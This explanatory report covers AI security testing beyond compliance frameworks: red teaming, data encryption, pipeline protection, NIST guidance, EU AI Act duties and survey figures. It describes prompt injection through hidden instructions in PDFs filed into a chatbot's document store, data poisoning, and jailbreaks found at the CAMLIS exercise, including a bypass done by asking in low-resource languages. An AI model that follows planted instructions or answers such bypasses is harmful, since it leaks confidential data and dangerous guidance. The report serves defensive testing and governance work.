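# Security testing of AI systems beyond compliance: red teaming, encryption and pipeline protection

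## What is protected, and what compliance means

Organisations that build or deploy AI systems face a growing set of frameworks, standards and laws about risk. To comply with one, an organisation adopts its published outcomes or controls, assigns responsibility for them and keeps records. An organisation can keep these records in good order and still do little of the technical work that security also requires. For AI systems, much of that work consists of three practices: attacking the system to find out how it fails, classifying and encrypting the data it uses, and securing the automated chain that builds and deploys it.

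### One chatbot and its parts

The example here is a manufacturer with a few thousand employees. Its staff ask a chatbot about leave rules, machine manuals and customer contracts, and the chatbot answers from the company's own documents. The company took an existing language model from a developer and trained it further on old help-desk exchanges so that its answers would match the house style.

Those exchanges are the training data. They contain names, complaints and sometimes salaries, which gives thieves a reason to copy them. A saboteur would instead plant malicious examples among them, an attack called data poisoning. It works because anyone who can manipulate the data a model learns from can also manipulate its decision logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in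 Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Training produces the model weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. A competitor who copied them would save the cost of training, and an intruder who could overwrite them could change every answer the chatbot gives. It takes far less effort to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before an employee types anything. The prompt might include an instruction to refuse questions about other people's pay. A curious employee would like to read that instruction to learn the model's limits, and anyone with permission to edit it can remove it in a few seconds.

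The document store holds the contracts, manuals and board papers. When an employee asks a question, software searches the store for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. An industrial spy would want to read the store more than any other part of the system. An outsider can also add text to it without breaking in. If a supplier emails a PDF and somebody files it, a sentence hidden in the PDF can reach the model. If that sentence is an instruction and the model follows it, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection.

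Employees' messages may contain a draft redundancy list or a question about sick pay that reveals a diagnosis. A nosy manager or an outsider on the network might want to read them, and the outsider could also try to alter them in transit. The logs keep copies of messages and answers so that engineers can trace faults. They are often stored separately from the main system, with looser access rules, and an intruder could read them or delete the lines that record the intrusion.

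The last part is the release pipeline, or MLOps pipeline, which gathers the data, adapts the model, runs tests, bundles the result with third-party software libraries, and puts it into service. It needs passwords and keys to most of the other parts, so an attacker who slips altered code into one library may reach all of those parts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it counts as AI.

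Security specialists classify possible damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who sees information, integrity as guarding against improper change or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. If a sales trainee asks about bonuses and gets back a paragraph of a board paper, confidentiality has failed. If a planted document leads the chatbot to give a fraudster's bank account as a supplier's, integrity has failed, even though nobody has read anything they should not have. If an intruder wipes the search index during a plant shutdown, availability has failed, because engineers cannot find the manuals they need.

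Sinha and colleagues argue that these headings still apply to AI systems, though the assets at risk are different. They also list harms that do not fit the headings well, such as damage to a user's mental health from what a model writes. The headings matter because a protection for one may do nothing for another. Encrypting the document store keeps a thief with a stolen disk from reading the contracts, but it does not stop a model from following an instruction in a PDF that an employee filed in good faith.

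### The three practices

AI red teaming is an organised search for the weaknesses of an AI system. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* adds that the testers often work with the system's developers and under controlled conditions. The testers first decide what the attacker they are imitating wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by much the same criteria. For the chatbot, they might imitate an ordinary employee who spends a week rephrasing a question to find out what colleagues earn, or a supplier who can only send in a PDF.

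Like red teaming, a penetration test is adversarial, but it usually has a different target. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, often with the tools that real attackers use. At the manufacturer they would try the login page, the server settings and the database permissions, and a programmer could fix most of what they found with a small code change. Red teamers test the model's behaviour, where Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a scoring rule. Because it is the same for every model, it is good for comparing models but poor at finding a weakness specific to this company's document store.

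In practice, red teaming is loosely defined. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated forms that blur into benchmarking, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria, along with a worry that some exercises are mainly for show. A company's statement that it "does red teaming" therefore carries little information by itself. AI red teams and conventional ones also appear to test different things. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the papers on conventional teams described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning for ordinary vulnerabilities or exploiting them. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do on the job, but a chatbot examined by only one kind of team could easily have large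 parts untested.

Data classification means labelling data by sensitivity so that rules on access, storage and encryption can be based on the label. NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. If the chatbot's answer quotes a confidential contract, both the answer and the log entry that stores it are therefore confidential. Encryption has to cover data at rest (on a disk), in transit (over a network) and in use (while a processor computes on it). Data in use is the hardest to protect because a model ordinarily has to work on readable text. Encryption also depends on who holds the keys, since a database that decrypts its contents for any program with a valid password will also decrypt them for an intruder who has stolen that password.

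Pipeline protection means controlling what goes into the automated chain and who can change it. Engineers keep development separate from the live service, give each step only the passwords it needs, and check that every dataset, model and library is the one they meant to use. For these checks, NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it, and digital signatures, which tie each revision to the person who made it. They also recommend recording where data came from in a ledger that allows additions but not edits, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. These measures don't prove that a file is harmless, because someone can sign a poisoned dataset.

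### The kinds of compliance instrument

"Compliant" can mean several different things. In the loosest sense, an organisation follows a voluntary framework, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Nobody issues a pass or a fail, and the evidence is whatever the organisation keeps for itself, usually policies, risk registers and notes of decisions. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, binds everyone within its scope. A regulator can demand evidence, commonly technical documentation and incident reports, and can penalise those who fail to produce it.

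A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its security but lets the organisation decide much of the content. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). A company that follows it decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks there, and chooses controls. It compares these with an annex of 93 possible controls and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, whether it has put each one in place, and why it has left out any in the annex. Although the company can exclude annex controls with a justification, it must follow all the clauses on running the system. According to the introduction, an assessment measures the ability to meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

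That annex partly covers all three practices. It has controls for classifying information, using cryptography and managing keys, access to source code, separating development from live systems, and managing changes. An organisation that adopts the testing control must define and implement security testing processes during development. But the text is generic, and none of the 93 controls mentions AI. The manufacturer could scan the chatbot's code, commission a penetration test of its login page and reasonably argue that it had met the testing control, because the wording doesn't require anyone to attack the model.

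A certificate confirms that an outside body has found an organisation to meet a standard. Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 is voluntary, and ISO puts the number of certified organisations in the tens of thousands. Auditors look at documents, such as the risk assessment and internal audit results, and at signs that staff follow them. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, a certification body's account of the process, describes a three-year cycle with an audit each year. A customer should first check the certificate's scope, because a certificate that covers only the manufacturer's payroll system does not cover its chatbot.

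An auditor's report gives more detail. The technology industry usually uses SOC 2, designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It needs an opinion signed by an independent accounting firm, but *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a vendor that had written its own "SOC 2" without an auditor. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, although Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* defines it to include protection against unauthorised access and disclosure. In a Type II report, the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months according to ERMProtect's *How SOC 2 Audits Safeguard Data and Elevate Customer Confidence*, and lists the tests and their results. For the chatbot, an auditor might check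 a sample of software changes to see whether somebody approved each one. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the company partly sets the standard it is judged against, because the criteria apply in light of the organisation's stated objectives, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains.

Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 is specific to AI, and the standards and guidance written for AI are new. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI. A companion specification on red teaming was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a testing and certification company. In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), whose thirteen principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing. HackerOne,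 which sells security tests, interprets this baseline in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* as requiring such tests before release, under both normal and adversarial conditions. In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (The name follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI.) In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline for one of five planned uses, ahead of a first public draft.

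### What a record proves and what an attack proves

Suppose the manufacturer's policy is to review access to the document store every quarter. An auditor finds four signed reviews and correctly concludes that the control worked all year. The next morning, a tester adds a PDF with a hidden instruction to the store, and the chatbot starts including extracts from customer contracts in its answers. The auditor's conclusion is still correct, because the audit covered only whether people did what the company had promised. The tester was checking whether someone with a given amount of access and patience could get the contracts out, which signed reviews can't show.

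Attacks also have limits. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed attack proves only that these testers found none with the methods and time they had. The next change to the model or the documents may introduce another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites the AI developer Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. Unlike attacks, records show who has to fix a vulnerability and by when.

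A company therefore has reason to want both, but whether companies get both is an empirical question. Do organisations that rely on frameworks skip red teaming, encryption and pipeline protection, and does it matter when they do? The first question is hard to answer because a company may skip a test for several reasons. If the manufacturer holds a certificate and has never tested its chatbot by attacking it, the certificate may have persuaded its managers that they had done enough. Or they may have had no one able to run the test and would have skipped it anyway. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with similar companies that hold no certificate. The second question requires examining cases in which something went wrong and whether the missing practice would have prevented it.

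## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and a trial of it by red teamers

When organisations in the United States talk about managing AI risk, they most often have the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in mind. It is voluntary and comes with long lists of security suggestions. In October 2024, a group of red teamers used one of its companion documents as a guide for attacking four companies' products.

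### How the framework is built

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, after a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops, according to the project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a hospital that reads X-rays with AI and a shop with a chatbot use the same text. Security is a small part of it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, lists "secure and resilient" as one of the NIST framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others range from validity to fairness.

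The core of the framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility across the whole organisation. A company applies the other three to particular systems, mapping the context and the risks, measuring those risks, and deciding what to do about each. NIST divides every function into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory is a single sentence describing an outcome. A separate Playbook suggests actions for reaching these outcomes. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile.

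Version 1.0 is still current, although NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not change the sentences on security. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

### One sentence on security

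Measure 2.7 is the outcome most directly relevant to security testing. In the version reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, an AI system's security and resilience, "as identified in the MAP function", are "evaluated and documented". The sentence does not specify who does the evaluating, by what method, how often, or what result would be good enough.

Because Measure 2.7 refers to the Map function, a company's own earlier work sets the scope of the evaluation. For example, if the manufacturer whose chatbot answers staff questions from company documents didn't identify a supplier's PDF as a way to attack the chatbot during mapping, Measure 2.7 gives it no reason to test for that attack. Under Measure 1.1, a company can also leave identified risks unmeasured, as long as it starts with the most significant ones and documents those it will not or cannot measure.

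The explanatory text for Measure 2.7 is more specific and lists three common concerns: adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data. The Playbook recommends running red-team exercises under adversarial or stress conditions and recording the conditions and results. It also suggests metrics, such as how long a tester needs to get past a safeguard.

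AI 600-1 goes further. Under Measure 2.7, it suggests red teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. It also suggests checking that fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safety and security controls. This check applies to the manufacturer, which fine-tuned a developer's model on its own help-desk exchanges and may have weakened the developer's safeguards.

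The profile's suggestions about data are mostly about privacy. One is to red-team the system to see whether it reveals samples of its training data or other confidential material. This test is useful for a chatbot trained on messages that mention salaries. Neither Measure 2.7 nor the matching privacy outcome, Measure 2.10, covers which data a company should encrypt or who should hold the keys.

NIST gives outside components more attention. "Value chain and component integration" is one of the profile's twelve risk areas, and its suggestions include keeping a list of approved suppliers and planning for incidents that begin with one of them. Under Manage 3.2 of the main framework, a company's regular maintenance includes monitoring the pre-trained models it builds on. But an approved supplier can ship a compromised file, and a company would need the hashes and signatures described earlier to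 detect it.

Following all of these suggestions would involve a good deal of security work, but NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them. Many will start with a spreadsheet, much of which others have already filled in. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls that companies use to handle several standards at once, records which of its controls overlap with each of the profile's numbered items, and how strongly. For instance, the outcome on keeping an inventory of AI systems intersects with a control on asset inventories. Such a mapping saves a compliance team from repeating paperwork, and the team can complete it without interacting with the AI system.

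### Two firms that align with Measure 2.7

Suppose the manufacturer and a competitor run nearly identical chatbots, and both state on their websites that they align with the NIST framework.

At the manufacturer, a security manager writes a four-page memo covering three risks from the mapping stage: an outsider reading the document store, someone tampering with the help-desk exchanges, and an outage. For each, the manager lists the likelihood, the impact and the existing protection. The manager rates the first risk "low" because a penetration test of the login page found nothing serious and the cloud provider has a SOC 2 report. A committee approves the memo and schedules a review for the following year. The exercise takes two days.

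The competitor's mapping also includes the risk that text from outside the company might reach the model. Two testers spend three weeks on a copy of the chatbot filled with invented contracts. They write 200 PDFs with hidden instructions, file them in the document store one at a time, and ask ordinary questions about leave and machine parts. In 24 cases, or 12%, the chatbot includes extracts from customer contracts in its answer. The engineers then add a filter that removes invisible text from incoming files, and only 3 of the same 200 PDFs succeed. The testers write 200 new PDFs with visible instructions worded like contract clauses, and 15 succeed. The final report gives the versions tested, all three results, and the name of the director who accepted the remaining risk.

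Both firms have evaluated security and resilience and documented it. A customer couldn't tell the firms apart from their websites, and would have to ask for the number of attempts, the version of the system and what happened in the failures. The manufacturer's memo may be accurate, but it covers only the risks on its list, which did not include the supplier's PDF.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes this as a "methodology void" because the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all call for risk assessment but do not prescribe how to do it. The description is fair, though the paper offers its own taxonomy to fill the void.

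NIST had reasons for leaving the method open. A memo is probably enough for a chatbot that reads out the canteen menu, and a compulsory three-week testing campaign would waste money. A test method fixed in January 2023 would also be out of date, since most of today's attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) came later. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) counts this flexibility as a strength, because organisations can fit their evidence and controls to their sector and their appetite for risk. The drawback is that an outsider learns very little about an organisation's testing from its claim to be "aligned" with the framework.

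That problem gets worse when a law attaches consequences to the word. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can clear a defendant even if the accusation is true. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. If it had stayed in force, courts might have had to decide whether a memo like the manufacturer's was enough for that defence.

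### The exercise at CAMLIS

In 2024, NIST ran a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account of the part that was open to the public. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. In September and October, they tried to make three applications break their rules: a meal planner, a travel adviser, and a film and television guide that was not supposed to reveal plot twists.

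The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second event, held in person in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised it with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, an article in The Decoder that draws on Wired's August 2025 reporting, describes the event as part of ARIA, with about 40 participants. Kennedy and colleagues treat it as a separate exercise that followed the pilot.

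The companies had applied to have their products attacked, and the organisers accepted four. According to The Decoder, the targets were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. At least one of the products answered questions from a collection of documents, as the manufacturer's chatbot does. The red teamers split into two teams and worked through a purpose-built test interface. They were asked to produce failures in six risk categories from NIST's generative AI profile, a published list of AI risks. They also had to judge how useful the profile was for planning attacks, which was one of the event's two stated aims.

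The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama, for example, gave information on joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Much of this took no programming. One participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that testers could often get past the safeguards with ordinary language.

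The figure of 139 counts successful attacks. There is no public record of how many attempts the teams made, how the successes were divided among the four products, or how serious each was. Nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the figure, so it can't show whether these products were weaker than others. It does show that capable outsiders, given about two days, found many faults that the companies, which were confident enough to volunteer, had not removed. We don't know whether any of the companies had aligned with the NIST framework beforehand, so the exercise can't show that relying on the framework left the faults in place.

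The exercise is more informative about the profile as a test plan. Some of NIST's categories were reportedly too vaguely defined to be useful in practice. Testers need to know what counts as a failure, and this is much clearer for some categories than for others. To test for leaks of private data, they can plant an invented salary in a document and see whether it comes out. The teams also looked for unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools, but two careful testers could read the same friendly conversation and disagree about whether it showed one. Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier criticism, including work by Kennedy, that popular lists of harms are too general for most engagements, and they designed the exercise partly in response. The participants' verdict is therefore plausible, but it came from an event set up by people who already held that view.

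No one has published the full report. The same participant confirmed this in a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and noted that the decision not to publish was made in January 2025, the month the US administration changed. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so this explanation relies on sources The Decoder does not name. Company representatives who attended the event could take the findings back to their employers. Other organisations that use the profile did not get the category-by-category account of which parts work as instructions to a tester and which need rewriting, which would have been the most valuable part for them.

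NIST (2025) reports results from the ARIA pilot, in which the agency tested the meal, travel and television applications with a fixed set of prompts, with red teamers, and with ordinary users. In the television task, plot twists stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information that a system should not reveal. Annotators read 508 conversations and judged, among other things, whether the application had broken its rules. In the first round, they reached that question 741 times and answered "unable to determine" in 111 of them, about 15%. If trained annotators have trouble judging whether an application has broken its rules, the vaguer categories in the profile will be even harder to judge.

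The pilot also shows that the choice of method, which Measure 2.7 leaves to the user, can change the result. NIST turned the annotators' judgements into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The travel application scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 with red teamers, but the meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.74 with red teamers. NIST warns against comparing one application's scores with another's, and three applications are too few to establish which method generally gives higher scores. Still, two companies with the same product could choose different methods, document them properly and reach opposite conclusions.

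### Attempts to score the gaps

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, audited three documents: the NIST framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's privacy regulator, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns across the three and calculated indices for the severity of the concerns, exposure to attack, the share left unresolved, and root causes. They found that the NIST framework fails to address 69.23% of the risks they identified, and that 80% of high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remained unresolved.

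The figure of 69.23% is more precise than the method allows. The smallest count that produces it is nine out of thirteen. The researchers drew up the list of concerns themselves, and the percentage depends on how finely they divided it. If nine of thirteen concerns were unaddressed and another team split one of the four addressed concerns into three, the result would be nine out of fifteen, or 60%, with no change to the framework. Whether a document "addresses" a concern is also a matter of degree, and a framework that describes outcomes will always do badly on a scale that rewards specific controls. NIST's sentence on security and resilience, for example, covers data poisoning as a security problem but requires no particular defence against it.

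The study shows only that the researchers found many security concerns for which the framework gives no specific instruction. The percentage does not measure what companies do. A firm could follow the framework, use the Playbook's suggestions and also test for every missing risk, while another could carelessly follow a document with a perfect score.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without percentages. It rates existing approaches on eight dimensions, including whether they assess different attack techniques separately. The NIST framework receives three ratings of "no" and two of "partial", as do the machine learning security principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers again assigned these ratings themselves, to show the need for the tool that the paper proposes. Both studies are well supported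 where they agree with the plain wording of the NIST framework, which describes results and leaves the method to the user. Readers can check this in the framework itself without relying on either study's scores.

### NIST's later security documents

Since 2023, NIST has put its more technical advice on AI security into separate publications. The most mature is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the current edition of the taxonomy as final, released on 24 March 2025. In the example of the two firms, the taxonomy would have helped the manufacturer most at the mapping stage, where someone reading through the types of attack would probably have come across the kind that hides instructions in documents.

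*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor, extends the taxonomy. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on attacks on AI agents, with a separate index for them. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026. Like the earlier edition, it is a reference work meant to inform other standards and future practice guides. It contains no requirements for companies to comply with, but they can use it to check whether their lists of risks are complete.

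The Cyber AI Profile connects AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many security departments already use for their other systems. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and attacks that AI makes easier. NIST released a preliminary draft and scheduled a workshop on it for 14 January 2026. For a company like the manufacturer, the main benefit may be that the security team, which is used to testing, would include the chatbot in the same routine as the mail server and the payroll database.

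The control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, come closest to filling the gap left by Measure 2.7. The catalogue contains specific requirements for matters such as access, encryption and software changes. NIST intends the overlays to cover components such as training data, test data, model weights and configuration settings. Of these, the manufacturer's memo covered only training data.

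Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, it released the annotated outline instead. NIST (2026) asked readers to suggest more controls and planned to move the material into two reports, 8605 and 8605A. When NIST updated the project's page in October 2026, the page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, such as a model that flags suspicious payments. The manufacturer's chatbot belongs under a different overlay, on adapting and using generative AI, for which NIST has listed no outline.

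These documents address much of the criticism that NIST's guidance is too general, but they do so piecemeal and are at different stages of completion. A company that adopted the framework in 2023 and did not follow NIST's later work would have missed all of them. Like the framework, they are voluntary for organisations outside the federal government.

### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also covers this subject, but as law, and two of its articles deal directly with security. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used to screen job applicants and decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include technical measures against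 poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 is more specific than Measure 2.7 because the legislators named the attacks, so a provider cannot omit one by forgetting it at the mapping stage. But it describes the properties of the finished system without setting a number of tests or saying who should run them. A provider also has to keep a risk management system and technical documentation, which a regulator can demand to see. A memo like the manufacturer's would be a weak defence if the regulator asked how the provider knew its measures worked.

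Article 55 does require developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them. The Act presumes systemic risk for any such model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Red teaming is therefore a legal duty for the largest developers in the European market, and the fine for neglecting it can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

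Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Act originally applied Article 15 to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so providers need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original dates.

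The manufacturer probably falls under neither article, even if it operates in Europe. A chatbot that explains leave rules is not a high-risk use, though one that ranked job applicants would be. Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model, and the manufacturer's modest extra training would not normally make it the provider of a new one. The developer may therefore have attacked the model thoroughly, as the law requires, but its testers never saw the store of customer contracts that the manufacturer later connected to the model.

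## Surveys of who tests, encrypts and secures pipelines

The manufacturer with the untested chatbot is invented, but most organisations that answered survey questions about AI security testing in 2025 and 2026 had not attacked their own AI systems either. It is much harder to tell from these surveys whether following a compliance framework is linked to testing, because hardly any compare organisations that follow one with organisations that don't.

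### The Cloud Security Alliance's list of measures

The most widely quoted figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025* (2025). The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud computing, ran the survey online in May 2025 and received 1,025 responses from IT and security professionals, about half of them in North America. Tenable, a security company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

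Respondents chose from a list of measures their organisation might be taking to protect AI systems, workloads and data in the cloud. *O estado da segurança de IA e nuvem 2025* (Baron, 2025), the Portuguese edition of the full report, gives the whole list. Complying with security frameworks came first, at 51%, followed by industry best practice (46%), audits of the safeguards around AI models (35%) and AI-specific access controls (34%). The practices most relevant to this section were near the bottom: AI security testing (26%), AI supply chain security (23%), classifying and encrypting AI data (22%) and MLOps security (15%). Only 5% said none of the measures applied to them.

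The shares of respondents reporting testing, encryption and MLOps security add up to 63%. Some respondents may have reported more than one of these practices, so at least 37% reported none of them. At most 15% reported all three.

Press accounts of surveys often go further than the wording of the options supports. Baron writes that 51% of organisations rely on frameworks such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or the EU's AI Act. The option covers "AI/cloud" security frameworks, so a company that follows only a general cloud standard could choose it. Choosing it also doesn't mean that a company relies on a framework instead of other security measures. The manufacturer would choose it, and so would its competitor, which spent three weeks attacking its own chatbot.

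The option on testing is similarly broad. Baron's example of AI security testing is red teaming, but a company might also count scanning its chatbot's code for ordinary flaws, so 26% is probably too high as an estimate of red teaming. The encryption figure is more likely to be too low, because the option combines encrypting data with labelling it. A company that encrypts every disk but has never labelled its data should not have chosen it. Tenable's *How Rapid AI Adoption Is Creating an Exposure Gap* shortens the result to "only 22% encrypt AI data", while Williams (2025), in *Most organisations neglect key security in rapid AI adoption*, correctly describes it as the share that both label and encrypt.

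Pipeline protection falls under two survey options, supply chain security and MLOps security. Checking the origin of a downloaded model, for example, could count as either. Between 23% and 38% of respondents chose at least one of the two.

Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* puts the figure for encryption at 21%, but the full report gives 22% in both its text and its charts. Campus Technology's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025) also gives 22%, so 21% is probably a copying error.

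A more important uncertainty is who answered, because Baron does not give the number of respondents for each question. About 11% of the organisations were not using AI, yet only 5% chose "none of these", which suggests that many non-users skipped the question. If everyone answered it, and only organisations using or piloting AI reported any measures, the rates among those organisations would be 29% for testing and 25% for encryption, but either way most had done neither.

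### Testing once and testing regularly

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a smaller survey, of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs), that asked about the NIST framework by name. IANS, which advises CISOs, ran the survey with the recruitment firm Artico Search in April and May 2026, according to *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026).

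In this group, 61% were aligning with the NIST framework and 66% had a separate AI policy. Technical controls were much rarer. Only 19% had defences against prompt injection, and 16% used AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing. About 71% had not yet carried out adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it was not currently a priority.

The figures of 16% and 71% appear to leave out 13% of the organisations. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 29% have tested their AI security. The most likely explanation is that 16% do red teaming regularly and another 13% have tested at some point without making it routine. On that reading, about 33 of the 113 organisations had run a test and about 18 of them kept testing. The manufacturer's competitor, with its 200 booby-trapped PDFs, would count among the 33, but not among the 18 if it never repeated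 the exercise.

BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes a SandboxAQ poll of more than 100 security leaders in the United States and the EU, 28% of whom had completed a full AI-specific security assessment. The figures of 26%, 28% and 29% are close partly by luck, since the three questions differ. IANS's figure comes from only 113 respondents, so even with a perfectly random sample its margin of error would be about plus or minus eight percentage points.

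The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, announced that red teaming had gone "from minority to majority practice in a single year", with 61% of practitioners now using AI in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. This figure is much higher than the others, but it measures how many practitioners use AI as a tool for attacking. A tester who asks a language model to draft a phishing email to the payroll department would count, even if nobody at the company has ever attacked an AI system.

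### What the totals can and cannot show

Of the 113 organisations, about 69 (61%) were aligned with the NIST framework and 80 (71%) had not tested. Those numbers add up to 149, so between 36 (32%) and 69 (61%) of the organisations were aligned with the framework but had not tested. These figures don't show whether the framework is taking the place of tests.

At least 36 of the 69 aligned organisations, or just over half, had therefore not tested their AI systems, so aligning with the framework does not guarantee testing. IANS's published totals do not show how many of the 33 organisations that did test were aligned, so it is unclear whether alignment makes testing less likely.

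| How the 33 organisations that tested might divide | Tested, among the 69 aligned | Tested, among the 44 others |
|---|---|---|
| All of them are aligned | 33 (48%) | 0 (0%) |
| Alignment makes no difference | 20 (29%) | 13 (30%) |
| None of them is aligned | 0 (0%) | 33 (75%) |

The framework appears to strongly encourage testing in the top row and seriously hinder it in the bottom row. Neither extreme is plausible, but the totals are equally consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

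The Cloud Security Alliance's figures have the same limitation. Since 51% of respondents complied with frameworks and 26% tested, the testing rate among framework users could be anywhere from 0% to 51%. The higher it was, the lower the rate among other respondents, which could range from 53% to 0%. Even so, the totals imply that at least 49% of framework users did no AI-specific testing, at least 57% did not both classify and encrypt their AI data, and at least 71% had no MLOps security practices.

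Baron goes further and suggests that many organisations stop at compliance. The minimum figures support this only in the sense that many organisations comply and do little else on the list. They don't show that compliance made those organisations stop. Checking that would require published testing rates for framework users and non-users separately, which anyone with the survey responses could easily tabulate.

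### A comparison between groups

The closest thing to such a tabulation is a comparison of organisations affected by the EU's AI Act with those that were not. It comes from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and protecting data. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings* summarises a late 2025 survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders, almost all of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Among the unaffected organisations, 84% had never carried out AI red teaming, compared with 61% of the affected ones.

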